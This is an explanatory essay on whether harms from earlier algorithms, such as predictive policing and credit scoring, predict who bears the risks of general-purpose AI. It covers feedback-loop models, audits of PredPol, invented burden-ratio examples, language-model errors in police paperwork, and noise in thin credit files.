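# Do Earlier Algorithmic Harms Predict Who Bears the Risks of General-Purpose AI?

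## What it means for past harms to predict future ones

Algorithmic harm is injury, loss or unfair treatment caused by how software works or how an organisation uses it. Journalists, academics and civil rights groups began to document it widely in the 2010s, mostly in software used to decide matters such as who gets a loan, which streets the police patrol and whose posts are removed. They repeatedly found that the harm fell more heavily on some groups than on others. General-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is now also used for some of the same decisions and for many other tasks. How well the earlier record predicts the newer risks depends partly on evidence and partly on what one means by harm and by prediction.

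### Three earlier systems, and what general-purpose AI changes

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to send officers. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, so earlier forecasts can affect the records used to make later ones.

Credit scoring uses a person's borrowing history to estimate the chance that they will repay a loan, and lenders use the score to approve loans and set interest rates. The estimate is less reliable for people with short histories because the software has little data about them.

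Automated content moderation scans posts on social platforms and removes, hides or flags those that seem to break the rules. It can fail by deleting harmless speech or by leaving abuse in place.

Each of these systems does one job. An organisation runs it, and the decision subject, the person the decision is about, usually has no say in its use. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call such systems task-specific, or predictive. Developers train them on examples with known answers, such as whether a past borrower repaid a loan, so they can hold some examples back and count the system's mistakes on them.

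Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, start with no particular use in mind. They train a language model largely by having it fill in missing words across an enormous body of text, and others then use it to write children's stories, draft legal documents, produce code or screen job applicants. Most of these uses are generative: the output is text, an image or a program, not a score. But an employer who asks a chatbot to rank applicants is using a generative model to do a predictive system's job, so the distinction between predictive and generative AI depends on the use as much as on the model.

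The people involved also change. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, distinguish providers, who make a model available, from deployers, who build it into a product or an office routine. A provider may know little about what its deployers are doing. Users choose to use the tool, while third parties are harmed by someone else's use of it, as when a fraudster clones a voice. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 how vulnerable different actors were to 24 AI risks. For nearly all of the risks, the experts rated both users and affected members of the public 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2 for the companies that supply computing power and data. The survey compares roles, so it doesn't show which of two users, such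 as a tax lawyer and a newly arrived refugee, fares worse.

### Exposure, failure rate and loss

A group's expected harm has three ingredients. Exposure is how often its members meet a situation in which a system could harm them. The failure rate is how often the system does harm them, given that exposure. Loss is what a failure costs the person after any help, appeal or compensation. Multiply the three for each kind of harm, then add up the kinds:

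$$H_g = \sum_k E_{g,k} \times F_{g,k} \times L_{g,k}$$

Here *g* is the group and *k* a kind of harm, such as bad medical advice or a wrongly refused loan.

This kind of calculation is common in risk analysis. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the version banks use for loans, which multiplies the share of borrowers who will default by the amount they will owe and the fraction the bank will not recover. (Banks measure "exposure" as a sum of money, whereas here it is a count of occasions.) Disaster planners take a similar approach, and *Disaster risk*, a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines potential loss as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. In frontier AI, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models criminal misuse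 as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, summed over types of attack. The paper describes its inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative, and its authors found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons. Because the model adds up harm by type of attack and not by the people attacked, it does not show who bears the harm.

Some safety standards use only two factors. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI. For comparing groups, it helps to split the probability into failure rate and exposure, because different people control them. A developer can measure and lower a failure rate in a laboratory, but exposure depends on who uses the tool, or on which institutions use it on whom.

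The loss from an error depends a good deal on circumstances outside the software. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that produces something offensive in one reply out of a hundred, which might be acceptable in a general assistant but not in a mental health service. Recovery also matters. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines severity as the size of the damage reduced by the chance that somebody notices in time and then corrects it. As a hypothetical example, suppose software wrongly spends €1,000 of a customer's money. A customer with a 90% chance of noticing in time and an 80% chance of then getting the money back has an expected loss of €280. For a customer whose chances are 50% and 40%, the expected loss is €800.

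### An invented example, and the burden ratio

In a made-up example, a town has 20,000 residents in group A and 80,000 in group B. A chatbot that answers their questions about taxes and benefits gets 6% of group A's questions wrong, perhaps because of language, and 2% of group B's. Each member of A asks two questions a year, and each member of B asks ten. If every wrong answer costs €50, the average yearly harm per person is 2 × 0.06 × €50 = €6 in group A and 10 × 0.02 × €50 = €10 in group B. Group B therefore suffers more harm, per person and in total, even though the chatbot's error rate is three times as high for group A.

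A group's burden ratio is its share of the harm divided by its share of the population, so a ratio of 1 means the group bears a proportionate share. Group A makes up 20% of the population and bears €120,000 of the €920,000 total, or 13%, so its ratio is 0.65. Group B's ratio is 1.09.

Suppose each wrong answer now costs members of A €150, because they have no accountant to catch it and no savings to cover the penalty. Their harm per person rises to €18 and their ratio to 1.55. Suppose there is also a second kind of harm, AI-generated fraud calls. One call in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the victim €400. Criminals call members of A five times a year and members of B, who have more to steal, ten times. That adds €20 per person in A and €40 in B.

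| Invented case | Harm per person, A | Harm per person, B | Burden ratio, A | Burden ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, equal loss | €6 | €10 | 0.65 | 1.09 |
| Wrong advice, A loses three times as much | €18 | €10 | 1.55 | 0.86 |
| Wrong advice, A loses three times as much, plus fraud calls | €38 | €50 | 0.80 | 1.05 |

Who bears the risk changes twice, even though the chatbot stays the same. An audit of the chatbot alone would have found group A worse off in every row.

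The ratio cannot exceed 1.25 for a group that makes up 80% of a population, even if that group bears all the harm, so it barely reflects harm to a majority. It also leaves out scale. If total harm fell by 90% and each group's share stayed the same, no ratio would change. Finally, it depends on the unit used to measure loss, which is hard to choose for harms such as humiliation or a night in jail.

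Averages can also understate harm when the people who use a chatbot most get the worst answers. Suppose half of group A asks four questions a year and gets 10% wrong answers, while the other half asks none but would have got 2% wrong. The group averages two questions and a 6% failure rate per person, which suggests a harm of €6 per head at €50 an error. The true harm is €10, because all the questions come from the half with the 10% failure rate. Counting errors per question asked avoids this mistake, but testing the chatbot on a representative sample of residents does not.

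### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that earlier harms predict later ones could mean that the same groups suffer, that the same mechanism operates, or that the harm is as large. People often shift between these meanings, but each requires different evidence.

The claim that the same groups suffer is about burden ratios. Testing it requires measuring harm by group for both the old systems and the new, including exposure and loss as well as error rates. Poor people also fare worse in floods, recessions and epidemics, so a forecast that they will fare worse from AI could be correct even if the history of algorithms had no bearing on the outcome. The forecast deserves more credit when it identifies a group that general disadvantage alone would not have predicted, or when it ranks several groups in the right order.

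A claim about mechanism is causal. A paired audit, which compares decisions on two cases that differ in only one trait, can show that a name or a dialect changes the outcome. To show why, researchers have to trace the effect to a source, such as biased records, and ideally check that removing the source closes the gap. The same groups can be affected through different mechanisms. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes a case from Kentucky, where release increased more for white defendants than for Black defendants after judges began to receive computerised risk scores. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban ones.

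Measuring the size of a harm requires a common unit and a baseline, which is the harm that would have occurred without the system. The formula used by Anterola and colleagues subtracts the harm that attackers would do without AI. Omitting the baseline can make a system's harm look larger or smaller than it is. Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which replacing judges' decisions with algorithmic predictions cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no rise in crime, and also reduced racial disparities. At least in simulation, a system can harm one group more than another and still harm both less than the people it replaced.

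### Where researchers disagree

The argument that general-purpose AI repeats existing inequality predates ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that web text overrepresents young people and people in rich countries because internet access is uneven. Crawling and filtering narrow the text further, and a model trained on what remains absorbs the dominant group's views and may amplify them. They also wrote that risks and benefits "do not accrue to the same people". Training uses energy and so contributes to climate change, which affects places like the Maldives and flood-hit Sudan early, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

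Most of their evidence concerns what goes into models and what stereotypes come out, not how many people are harmed. One of their observations even points the other way. They note that people who own voice assistants are likely to have money and speak a variety of language that the device handles well, so they are more exposed to any harm that comes from using it.

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to agents, AI systems that take actions with limited supervision. They list four traits that make a system more agentic: reaching a goal without instructions on how, affecting the world without a human in between, behaving as if pursuing a measurable objective, and planning over a long horizon. They expect "the perpetuation of the same harms and the creation of novel ones", because companies will deploy such systems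 to serve their own interests and not those of the people most at risk. They stress slow, diffuse harms, and their example is a single rent-setting algorithm that may have raised housing costs across the United States, even though each individual decision seems minor. They expect the burden to fall on "marginalized or unconsidered stakeholders". The word "unconsidered" is a hedge, since people whom nobody considered need not be people whom earlier systems harmed.

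Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks into 14 categories. They see ample evidence that AI harms marginalised communities disproportionately, and acknowledge that wide adoption of these models may bring new problems and complicate old ones. They note, though, that the papers they reviewed indicate the range of researchers' concerns, so the review is not a count of actual harms.

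Wang and colleagues make the clearest case for treating predictive and general-purpose AI separately. Predictive systems all help somebody decide about a person, so they raise a common set of worries about fairness, transparency and accountability. General-purpose models can fail in ways that have no such common core, such as a security hole in generated code, an invented citation in a legal brief or an unsuitable bedtime story. Testing differs too, because a model with no set task has no set of right answers to score it against, and benchmark results are often a poor guide to real work. Wang and colleagues accept that the old concerns apply in full when someone uses a general-purpose model for hiring, lending or housing. On their account, then, past harms should help predict future ones where a general-purpose model does the work of a predictive system, but carry no special weight as evidence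 elsewhere.

That seems right about mechanisms, but we can conclude less from it about who is harmed. A tenant who relies on a legal citation invented by an AI model may lose their flat, while a richer tenant would have had a lawyer check it. The error is new, but the loss falls on poorer people, as it has before. Harms are also hard to compare. Raman and colleagues observe that much research on generative AI examines how outputs depict groups, and it is hard to say whether a demeaning description is a larger harm than a refused mortgage.

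Narayanan argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, and that the organisation around it matters more. Both camps tend to focus on the model instead. Employers use automated video interviews and personality games mostly to hire retail and call-centre workers, and seldom to hire the engineers who build them. The burden therefore falls on people with lower incomes even if the software treats every applicant alike. No standard definition of fairness captures this, because each applies to one system at a time. In the Netherlands, authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud in the 2010s, and the scandal brought down the government. Narayanan thinks the problem was that people lacked a workable way to appeal. In the terms used above, the hiring case is about exposure and the Dutch case is about loss.

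Narayanan does not dismiss error rates altogether. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener after a finding of gender bias, and British police changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He counts these as rare cases in which the algorithm itself was the problem. His essay covers decision-making systems and leaves generative AI aside, so applying his argument to chatbots is an inference. The inference looks strong for an employer or a benefits office that adopts a general-purpose model. It is weaker for a person using a chatbot alone, with no caseworker or judge between the output and the harm. A study could test it by following two institutions that deploy the same model on similar people. If Narayanan is right, their burden ratios could differ widely, and the model's failure rates would not be enough to tell which institution had the worse ratio.

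## Predictive policing and the feedback from police records

US police departments began using crime forecasts in the early 2010s. Place-based software forecasts where and when crimes will happen, and person-based software forecasts who will commit or suffer one. Both rely on police records, which cover only the crimes that officers noticed or somebody reported. Critics warned early on that the software would send officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrolled most. The mathematics behind that warning is sound, but there is less evidence that this happened in practice than many accounts suggest.

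### What the software takes in and what officers receive

The best-documented place-based product is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Each department set up an automatic feed of its crime reports, and the software used only the type, place and time of each crime. According to The Markup, a US news organisation that investigates technology, the feed included both reports from the public and incidents that officers came across themselves.

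The formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. The software divides a city into squares about 500 feet on a side and estimates the rate of crime in each square *n* at time *t*:

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

Here μ is the square's background rate and each *t_i* is the time of a past recorded crime. Each one raises the estimate by an amount that depends on θ, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. For each shift, officers received a map of the squares with the highest estimates, and the company advised them to "get in the box" when they had free time. In some cities, officers often drove to these squares and did their paperwork there.

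Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which began in 2012, is the main example of person-based prediction. It scored people on their risk of involvement in gun violence, using facts such as how often they had been shot, their age at their latest arrest and their arrests for violence or weapons. *Predictive policing and algorithmic fairness* (Hung and Yen, 2023) explains that everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, whether or not they had been convicted. A gunshot victim with no arrest got none. Police visited some people on the list at home, with letters explaining why they were at risk. In 2013 a commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent record, to warn him against committing further crimes.

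Black men made up 15% of Chicago's population but 85% of the people with the highest score. They also made up about 72% of the city's homicide victims in 2017, so an accurate list of people in danger would have been heavily Black. The harm depended on how the police used the scores, and Hung and Yen report that the department let every officer see them without proper training in how to use them.

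### Balls in an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple model of the feedback problem. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds one ball for every crime on record, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. She adds another ball of the same colour only if she finds a crime there. She learns nothing that day about the neighbourhood she did not visit.

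The share of red balls is therefore both the software's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A tomorrow. The model assumes, favourably to the police, that an officer finds crime at its true rate wherever she goes. The estimate still goes wrong, because a neighbourhood with more balls gets more visits, and more visits add more balls even when crime is no more common there.

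If the two neighbourhoods have identical crime rates, the urn settles on a split that depends on its starting contents and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. If the rates differ at all, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, so B ends up with 100% of the patrols although it has 52.4% of the crime.

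"Eventually" can be a long time, though. Suppose the urn starts with 100 records for each neighbourhood. On average, each pile grows in proportion to its own size times its crime rate, which gives

$$\frac{N_A}{100} = \left(\frac{N_B}{100}\right)^{10/11}$$

where *N* is the number of records. Ignoring luck, the patrols shift like this:

| Patrols so far | Records in A | Records in B | B's share of patrols |
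|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| about 15,000 | 811 | 1,000 | 55% |
| about 134,000 | 5,767 | 8,650 | 60% |
| about 1.4 million | 53,367 | 100,000 | 65% |

The estimate briefly matches the true value after about 3,300 patrols, then moves past it. At ten patrols a day, B would take about 37 years to reach 60%.

The starting records matter much more. Suppose police used to patrol A heavily, so the urn starts with 200 records for A and 100 for B, while the true rates remain 10% and 11%. A gets two-thirds of the first patrols. After 22,000 patrols it still gets 62%, and B does not catch up until nearly four million patrols. The theorem about the final state is irrelevant to anyone living in A, because the old records determine how many police they see.

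Real software stops counting old crimes, which speeds up the drift. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with drug crime data from Oakland, California, by giving each ball a 1% chance of vanishing every round. The fair split of patrols between the two areas with the most recorded incidents was 56.7% to 43.3%, but within 1,000 simulated days the busier area was getting essentially all the patrols.

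### Reports from residents, and a correction

Residents also report crimes, and they do so whether or not an officer is nearby. Adding their reports to the urn changes the result a great deal. A's final share of patrols becomes

$$x = \frac{1 + r - \sqrt{(1 + r)^2 - 4rs}}{2}$$

where *s* is A's true share of crime. The number *r* is the total weight of residents' reports divided by the weighted gap between the crime rates that patrols find in B and in A. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally in the 10% and 11% example, *r* is 21 and A settles at 46.4% of patrols, against a true share of 47.6%. The runaway has shrunk to a small tilt. A bigger difference in crime leaves a bigger tilt. When the same formula compares Oakland's most-recorded area with a randomly chosen one, the busy area ends up with about 66% of patrols, where 61% would be proportionate.

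This depends on residents everywhere reporting crime at the same rate, but they do not. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics has repeatedly found that white victims of violence are less likely to go to the police than Black or Latino victims.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If the software sends police to A 90% of the time, it should discard 90% of the crimes that patrols find in A and only 10% of those they find in B. It should keep all the crimes that residents report. In simulations with PredPol's input filtered this way, the forecasts were noisy but fluctuated around the true rates. The filter works only if the records distinguish crimes that officers came across from crimes that residents phoned in, and crime reports from Plainfield, New Jersey, one of PredPol's customers, did not make that distinction.

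### The Oakland simulation

The data and code for that work came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, whose *To predict and serve?* (2016) made the feedback loop widely known. They needed an estimate of crime that did not come from the police, so they chose drug use, which public health surveys measure. They combined the 2011 national drug survey with a simulated population matching Oakland's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as areas outside them.

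They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same. To test for feedback, they assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed the extra crimes back in. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted squares and for the rest kept growing. Because the 20% is an assumption, the test shows what would happen if patrols find more crime, but not how much more they find.

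PredPol's defenders objected that the company did not forecast drug crime and relied on crime reports instead of arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data included reports without arrests, and that she had chosen drug crime because a measure of it existed outside police records. The Markup later found four departments using PredPol to predict drug crime, against the company's advice.

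### What 5.9 million predictions looked like

In 2021 The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo became the first outside the company to analyse its real forecasts across the country. They found the forecasts on an unsecured server and examined 5.9 million of them, made between 2018 and 2021 for 38 US cities and counties. They matched each forecast to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people.

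In at least 84% of the jurisdictions, the 5% of block groups that the software targeted most had a larger proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. They had a larger proportion of white residents in only 21% of jurisdictions. On average, the Black share of the population was 28% higher in these block groups, the Latino share 16% higher and the white share 17% lower. The share of households earning under $45,000 was 18% higher, and the share earning over $200,000 was 26% lower. The relationship was weaker across all block groups, with a median correlation of 0.16 between predictions and the Black population, and of 0.27 between predictions and low-income households. Ten places did not follow the trend, some because the software repeatedly targeted shopping-centre car parks in well-off white areas.

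Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, replied that the software held no information about race or income, and that areas received more patrol boxes because people there reported more crime. He also called the journalists' data incomplete and erroneous, but they had already removed the out-of-contract predictions he complained about. His argument about crime reports deserves more attention than it usually gets, because if residents' calls drive the forecasts, the extra patrols go partly to people who asked for them. But the police data also included incidents that officers had found themselves, and the company had evidence that the disparity could be large. In a 2018 paper, its founders estimated that Latino residents of Indianapolis would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They devised a version that spread patrols more evenly, but it was less accurate,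 and the company did not adopt it. MacDonald said it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

A prediction exposes residents to harm only if an officer acts on it, and there is little evidence on whether officers did. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day. Only 13 of the 38 agencies answered questions, and 11 of those said they had stopped using the software.

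*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (The Markup, 2023) tested predictions for Plainfield, the one town with usable records of patrols. Plainfield told The Markup that it had hardly looked at the forecasts it bought, so it is a poor case study of harm but a fairly clean test of accuracy. Of 23,631 predictions from 2018 that no patrol had visited, fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type, in the predicted place and shift.

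That rate was bound to be low, because police recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the period, while the software issued 80 predictions a day. Even if each crime had matched one prediction, the rate would have been only about 1.4%. The software anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, but The Markup gives this figure less weight because officers have to act on predictions before they know which are right. Sending officers out on wrong predictions can also cause harm. As the criminologist David Weisburd said in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

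### The Los Angeles trial

The strongest evidence on the company's side comes from a randomised experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes. A random draw decided whether the boxes came from the algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

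*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), a study whose researchers included PredPol's founders, compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days. Black, Latino and white people made up similar shares of arrests on both, and total arrests in each division were not significantly higher on algorithm days. Inside the boxes, arrests were about twice as high on algorithm days, with 208 compared to 102 in the Southwest division, for example. But the algorithm's boxes also contained more crime, and arrests per reported crime were the same or lower.

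The trial and the Oakland simulation use different baselines, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Lum and Isaac compared the forecasts with an estimate of where drug crime happened, while Brantingham and colleagues compared them with the choices of human analysts. If the analysts' maps were already skewed towards Black and Latino neighbourhoods, an equally skewed algorithm would pass the test. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the arrests were already biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches. The design would also tend to miss a feedback loop. The department kept one set of crime records, so the analysts also had access to anything that patrols added on algorithm days, and a growing bias could have appeared in both the algorithm's forecasts and the analysts' maps.

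So the trial is good evidence that PredPol, when it forecast crimes that victims report, was no worse than the analysts it replaced. The researchers are pessimistic about software that forecasts crimes police can choose whether to pursue, such as drug possession, or that learns from arrests.

### Where predictive policing stands in 2026

The best-known predictive policing products of the 2010s have been discontinued. Chicago ended its list in November 2019. Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023, when SoundThinking, a company known for its gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol-planning product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality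 traits, but the ban does not cover forecasts of where crime will occur.

Police still use predictive policing, usually as part of a larger system. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop, the law professor Elizabeth Joh described its use as growing. She expected forecasts to merge with number-plate readers, video analysis and social media monitoring on platforms that private companies sell. She also described a "handoff problem", in which an officer who has seen many predictions for one part of town may start to favour it on other days, a use of the predictions that nobody designed or recorded.

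### Language models in police work

Police forces are testing general-purpose models for paperwork. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 tasks that police in England and Wales could give to large language models, and forces are already testing several of them. The 15 tasks include summarising intelligence, transcribing and translating interviews, drafting witness statements, filling in risk assessments and writing the case summary that prosecutors read.

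Some of these tasks could recreate the loop. If a model condenses a year of police intelligence about a housing estate into a page, officers might use it to decide where to look, and next year's summary would draw on their notes. Risk assessments can do the same to a person if a high score brings more police attention, which then adds entries to their file. Transcribing an interview or blacking out names contributes much less to the loop, because officers don't use either task to decide where to go.

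The feedback loop can also harm a group through too little policing. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) gives the example of a tool that sorts incoming reports and keeps putting off a type of crime that mostly affects one group. Fewer investigations would then leave fewer records, and the crime would look less common than it is.

Relins and Birks argue that we can learn little about general-purpose models from evidence about older police software. Auditors can break down a risk score's error rate by race, but a written summary may call one group "aggressive" and another "distressed" without making any countable error. They want police to pause operational use until researchers have tested the models on specific police tasks. They are persuasive about measurement. The correction that Ensign and colleagues designed illustrates the difficulty,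 because software can discard 90% of a set of crime counts, but nobody knows how to remove slant from a paragraph in the same way. Their argument applies less well to the feedback loop, which arises because police collect most of their information where they already are, whatever software they use.

Invented facts are a newer problem. When Hertfordshire's police tested a tool that drafts witness statements from interviews, one draft described a woman as of average height with brown hair, although the witness had not described her. Calder and colleagues point out that an addition like this can make a weak case look strong enough to charge, or ruin a sound case if the defence uses it to discredit an honest witness. They also warn that models may misread dialect, or the speech of people with learning difficulties or limited English, which could distort some victims' accounts. Their 42 examples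 are mostly scenarios, and they do not report how often such errors occur or in whose cases.

Even without those rates, arrest figures suggest who would bear most of the errors in suspects' files. The Markup found that police arrested Black people at a higher rate than white people in 26 of the 29 US jurisdictions with usable data, and at more than three times the rate in over a third of them. If a model added a false detail to one file in a hundred, regardless of race, a group arrested at three times the rate of another would have three times as many false details per person.

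The effect of an error in a police case summary depends on whether anyone checks the summary. In England and Wales, the summary is the basis of the prosecution when a defendant pleads guilty, so a false detail in it may never be tested in cross-examination. Officers are supposed to catch such errors first, but Relins and Birks doubt that they can do so and still save time, because checking a summary properly means rereading the material it summarises.

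Such errors can also affect people whom nobody was investigating. In 2025 police intelligence, some of it inaccurate, informed a decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters from a football match in England. The chief constable of West Midlands Police later wrote that an incorrect item about a match between Maccabi and West Ham had come from Microsoft Copilot. The history of predictive policing would not have suggested that visiting football fans were at risk.

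## Credit scoring and the cost of thin data

The problem in credit scoring is often too little data, whereas in predictive policing it was too much, because a police file grows when officers pay attention to someone. A credit file grows when somebody lends to a person, so people whom lenders refuse have few records, and the next lender has less information about them. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States, where researchers have linked credit files to estimates or records of people's race and income.

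### What a credit score estimates

A US credit score usually runs from 300 to 850. It ranks people by the chance that they will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next two years, according to *Credit Scores* (2024), which compares a widely used score with a machine-learning model. Scoring companies use only loan records held by private credit bureaus. They say in their marketing material that payment history accounts for about 35% of the variation in scores, amounts owed for 30%, length of history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of loan types for 10% each. The law bars them from using race, sex, salary or location.

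In a 2025 correction to its earlier figures, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that 2.7% of adults, or 7 million people, had no credit record in 2020, and another 9.8% had a record too sparse or too old to score. Its widely quoted earlier estimate that 11% had no record in 2010 was nearly double the corrected figure of 5.8%, mainly because the older data left out files that held only closed accounts, debts in collection or deferred student loans.

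Other people have scores based on very little data. Suppose one borrower misses 1% of her monthly payments and another misses 5%. The first has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a missed payment and the second has a 54% chance, so one clean year is weak evidence of which kind of borrower someone is. Over ten years, the chances fall to 30% and 0.2%. The first borrower is about 140 times as likely as the second to get through ten years without a missed payment, but only 1.6 times as likely to get through one.

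### Two equally reliable borrowers

Economists call the gap between a score and a person's true reliability noise. A sensible lender gives a noisy score less weight and leans more on what it knows about applicants in general. If both reliability and noise follow bell curves, its best estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{h\,s + h_0\,\mu}{h + h_0}$$

where *s* is the applicant's score and μ is the average reliability of applicants. The precision of the score, *h*, is one divided by the variance of its noise, and *h₀* is one divided by the variance of reliability among applicants.

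In an invented example, applicants' reliability averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and a lender approves anyone whose estimated reliability is at least 56. Ana and Ben both have a true reliability of 60, so a lender that knew this would approve both. Ana's long credit file gives a score with a typical error of 5 points, and Ben's short file gives one with a typical error of 10. The lender averages each score with the population mean, giving less weight to scores with larger errors. Even if both scores are exactly 60, the lender estimates Ana's reliability at (0.04 × 60 + 0.01 × 50) / 0.05 = 58 and approves her, but estimates Ben's at (0.01 × 60 + 0.01 × 50) / 0.02 = 55 and refuses him.

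Scores vary, so Ben would sometimes get through. The table shows how often.

| Invented example, cutoff at 56 | Long file | Short file |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the applicant's own score | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of approval, true reliability 60 | 69% | 42% |
| Chance of approval, true reliability 50 | 7% | 12% |
| Approval rate, all applicants | 25% | 20% |

In this example, people with long and short files are equally reliable, and 27% of each group deserve approval. The lender has no prejudice and makes the best use of what it knows. A lender that ignored file length would still approve Ben only 60% of the time. If people with short files were also less reliable on average, say 45 points instead of 50, a lender that took this into account would approve Ben only 24% of the time, because it would judge him partly by the average for people with short files.

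Noise also helps some people, since an unreliable applicant has a better chance of approval with a short file. The effect on a whole group depends on the cutoff. If the lender lowered it to 44, it would approve 80% of short-file applicants and 75% of long-file ones. Thin data reduces a group's approvals when lenders are selective and can increase them when lenders approve most applicants.

### The accuracy gap in US mortgages

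The main evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), for which Blattner and Nelson linked the credit files of 50 million Americans to mortgage, property and marketing data. Nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid a mortgage, so they checked whether the applicant fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity line in the following two years.

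They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking would get 1. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC was 0.805 for racial and ethnic minorities and 0.863 for other applicants. For the poorest quarter of applicants it was 0.787, compared with 0.868 for the rest.

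The gap might exist because the scoring formula fits the majority better. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the files of about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts about each. They trained a separate model for each group, and then gave the smaller group more weight. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

Differences in the contents of credit files explained more, accounting for roughly half of the accuracy gap. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also more likely to have a past default, which makes the next one harder to predict. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted, and adding records of payday loans did not shrink it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that minority and low-income households have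 less steady incomes, which would make a first default hard to predict from any file, but their evidence is only suggestive.

They then estimated a model of a lender that sees a credit score and other information, such as the size of the down payment. The noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation about 2.2 times that of the noise in other applicants' scores. When they made the scores equally precise for both groups in the model and left everyone's true risk unchanged, minority approvals rose by 8 percentage points. Lenders had approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others, so equal precision closed about half the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer refusals of people who deserved a loan.

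Blattner and Nelson write in their summary that equal precision would halve the gap for "disadvantaged groups", but approvals for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points. Better information helped lenders identify good borrowers among these applicants, but also bad risks they had been approving by mistake. The invented example shows the same two effects.

The study also found little sign of prejudice among lenders. US banks lend more freely shortly before regulators examine their record in poorer areas, so the default rate on the extra loans shows how risky borderline borrowers are. That rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. If lenders had held minorities to a higher standard, the minority rate should have been clearly lower.

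Blattner and Nelson warn that the gap may perpetuate itself, because people who cannot borrow cannot build the credit history they need to get a loan. They do not measure how strong this effect is.

### From logistic regression to random forests

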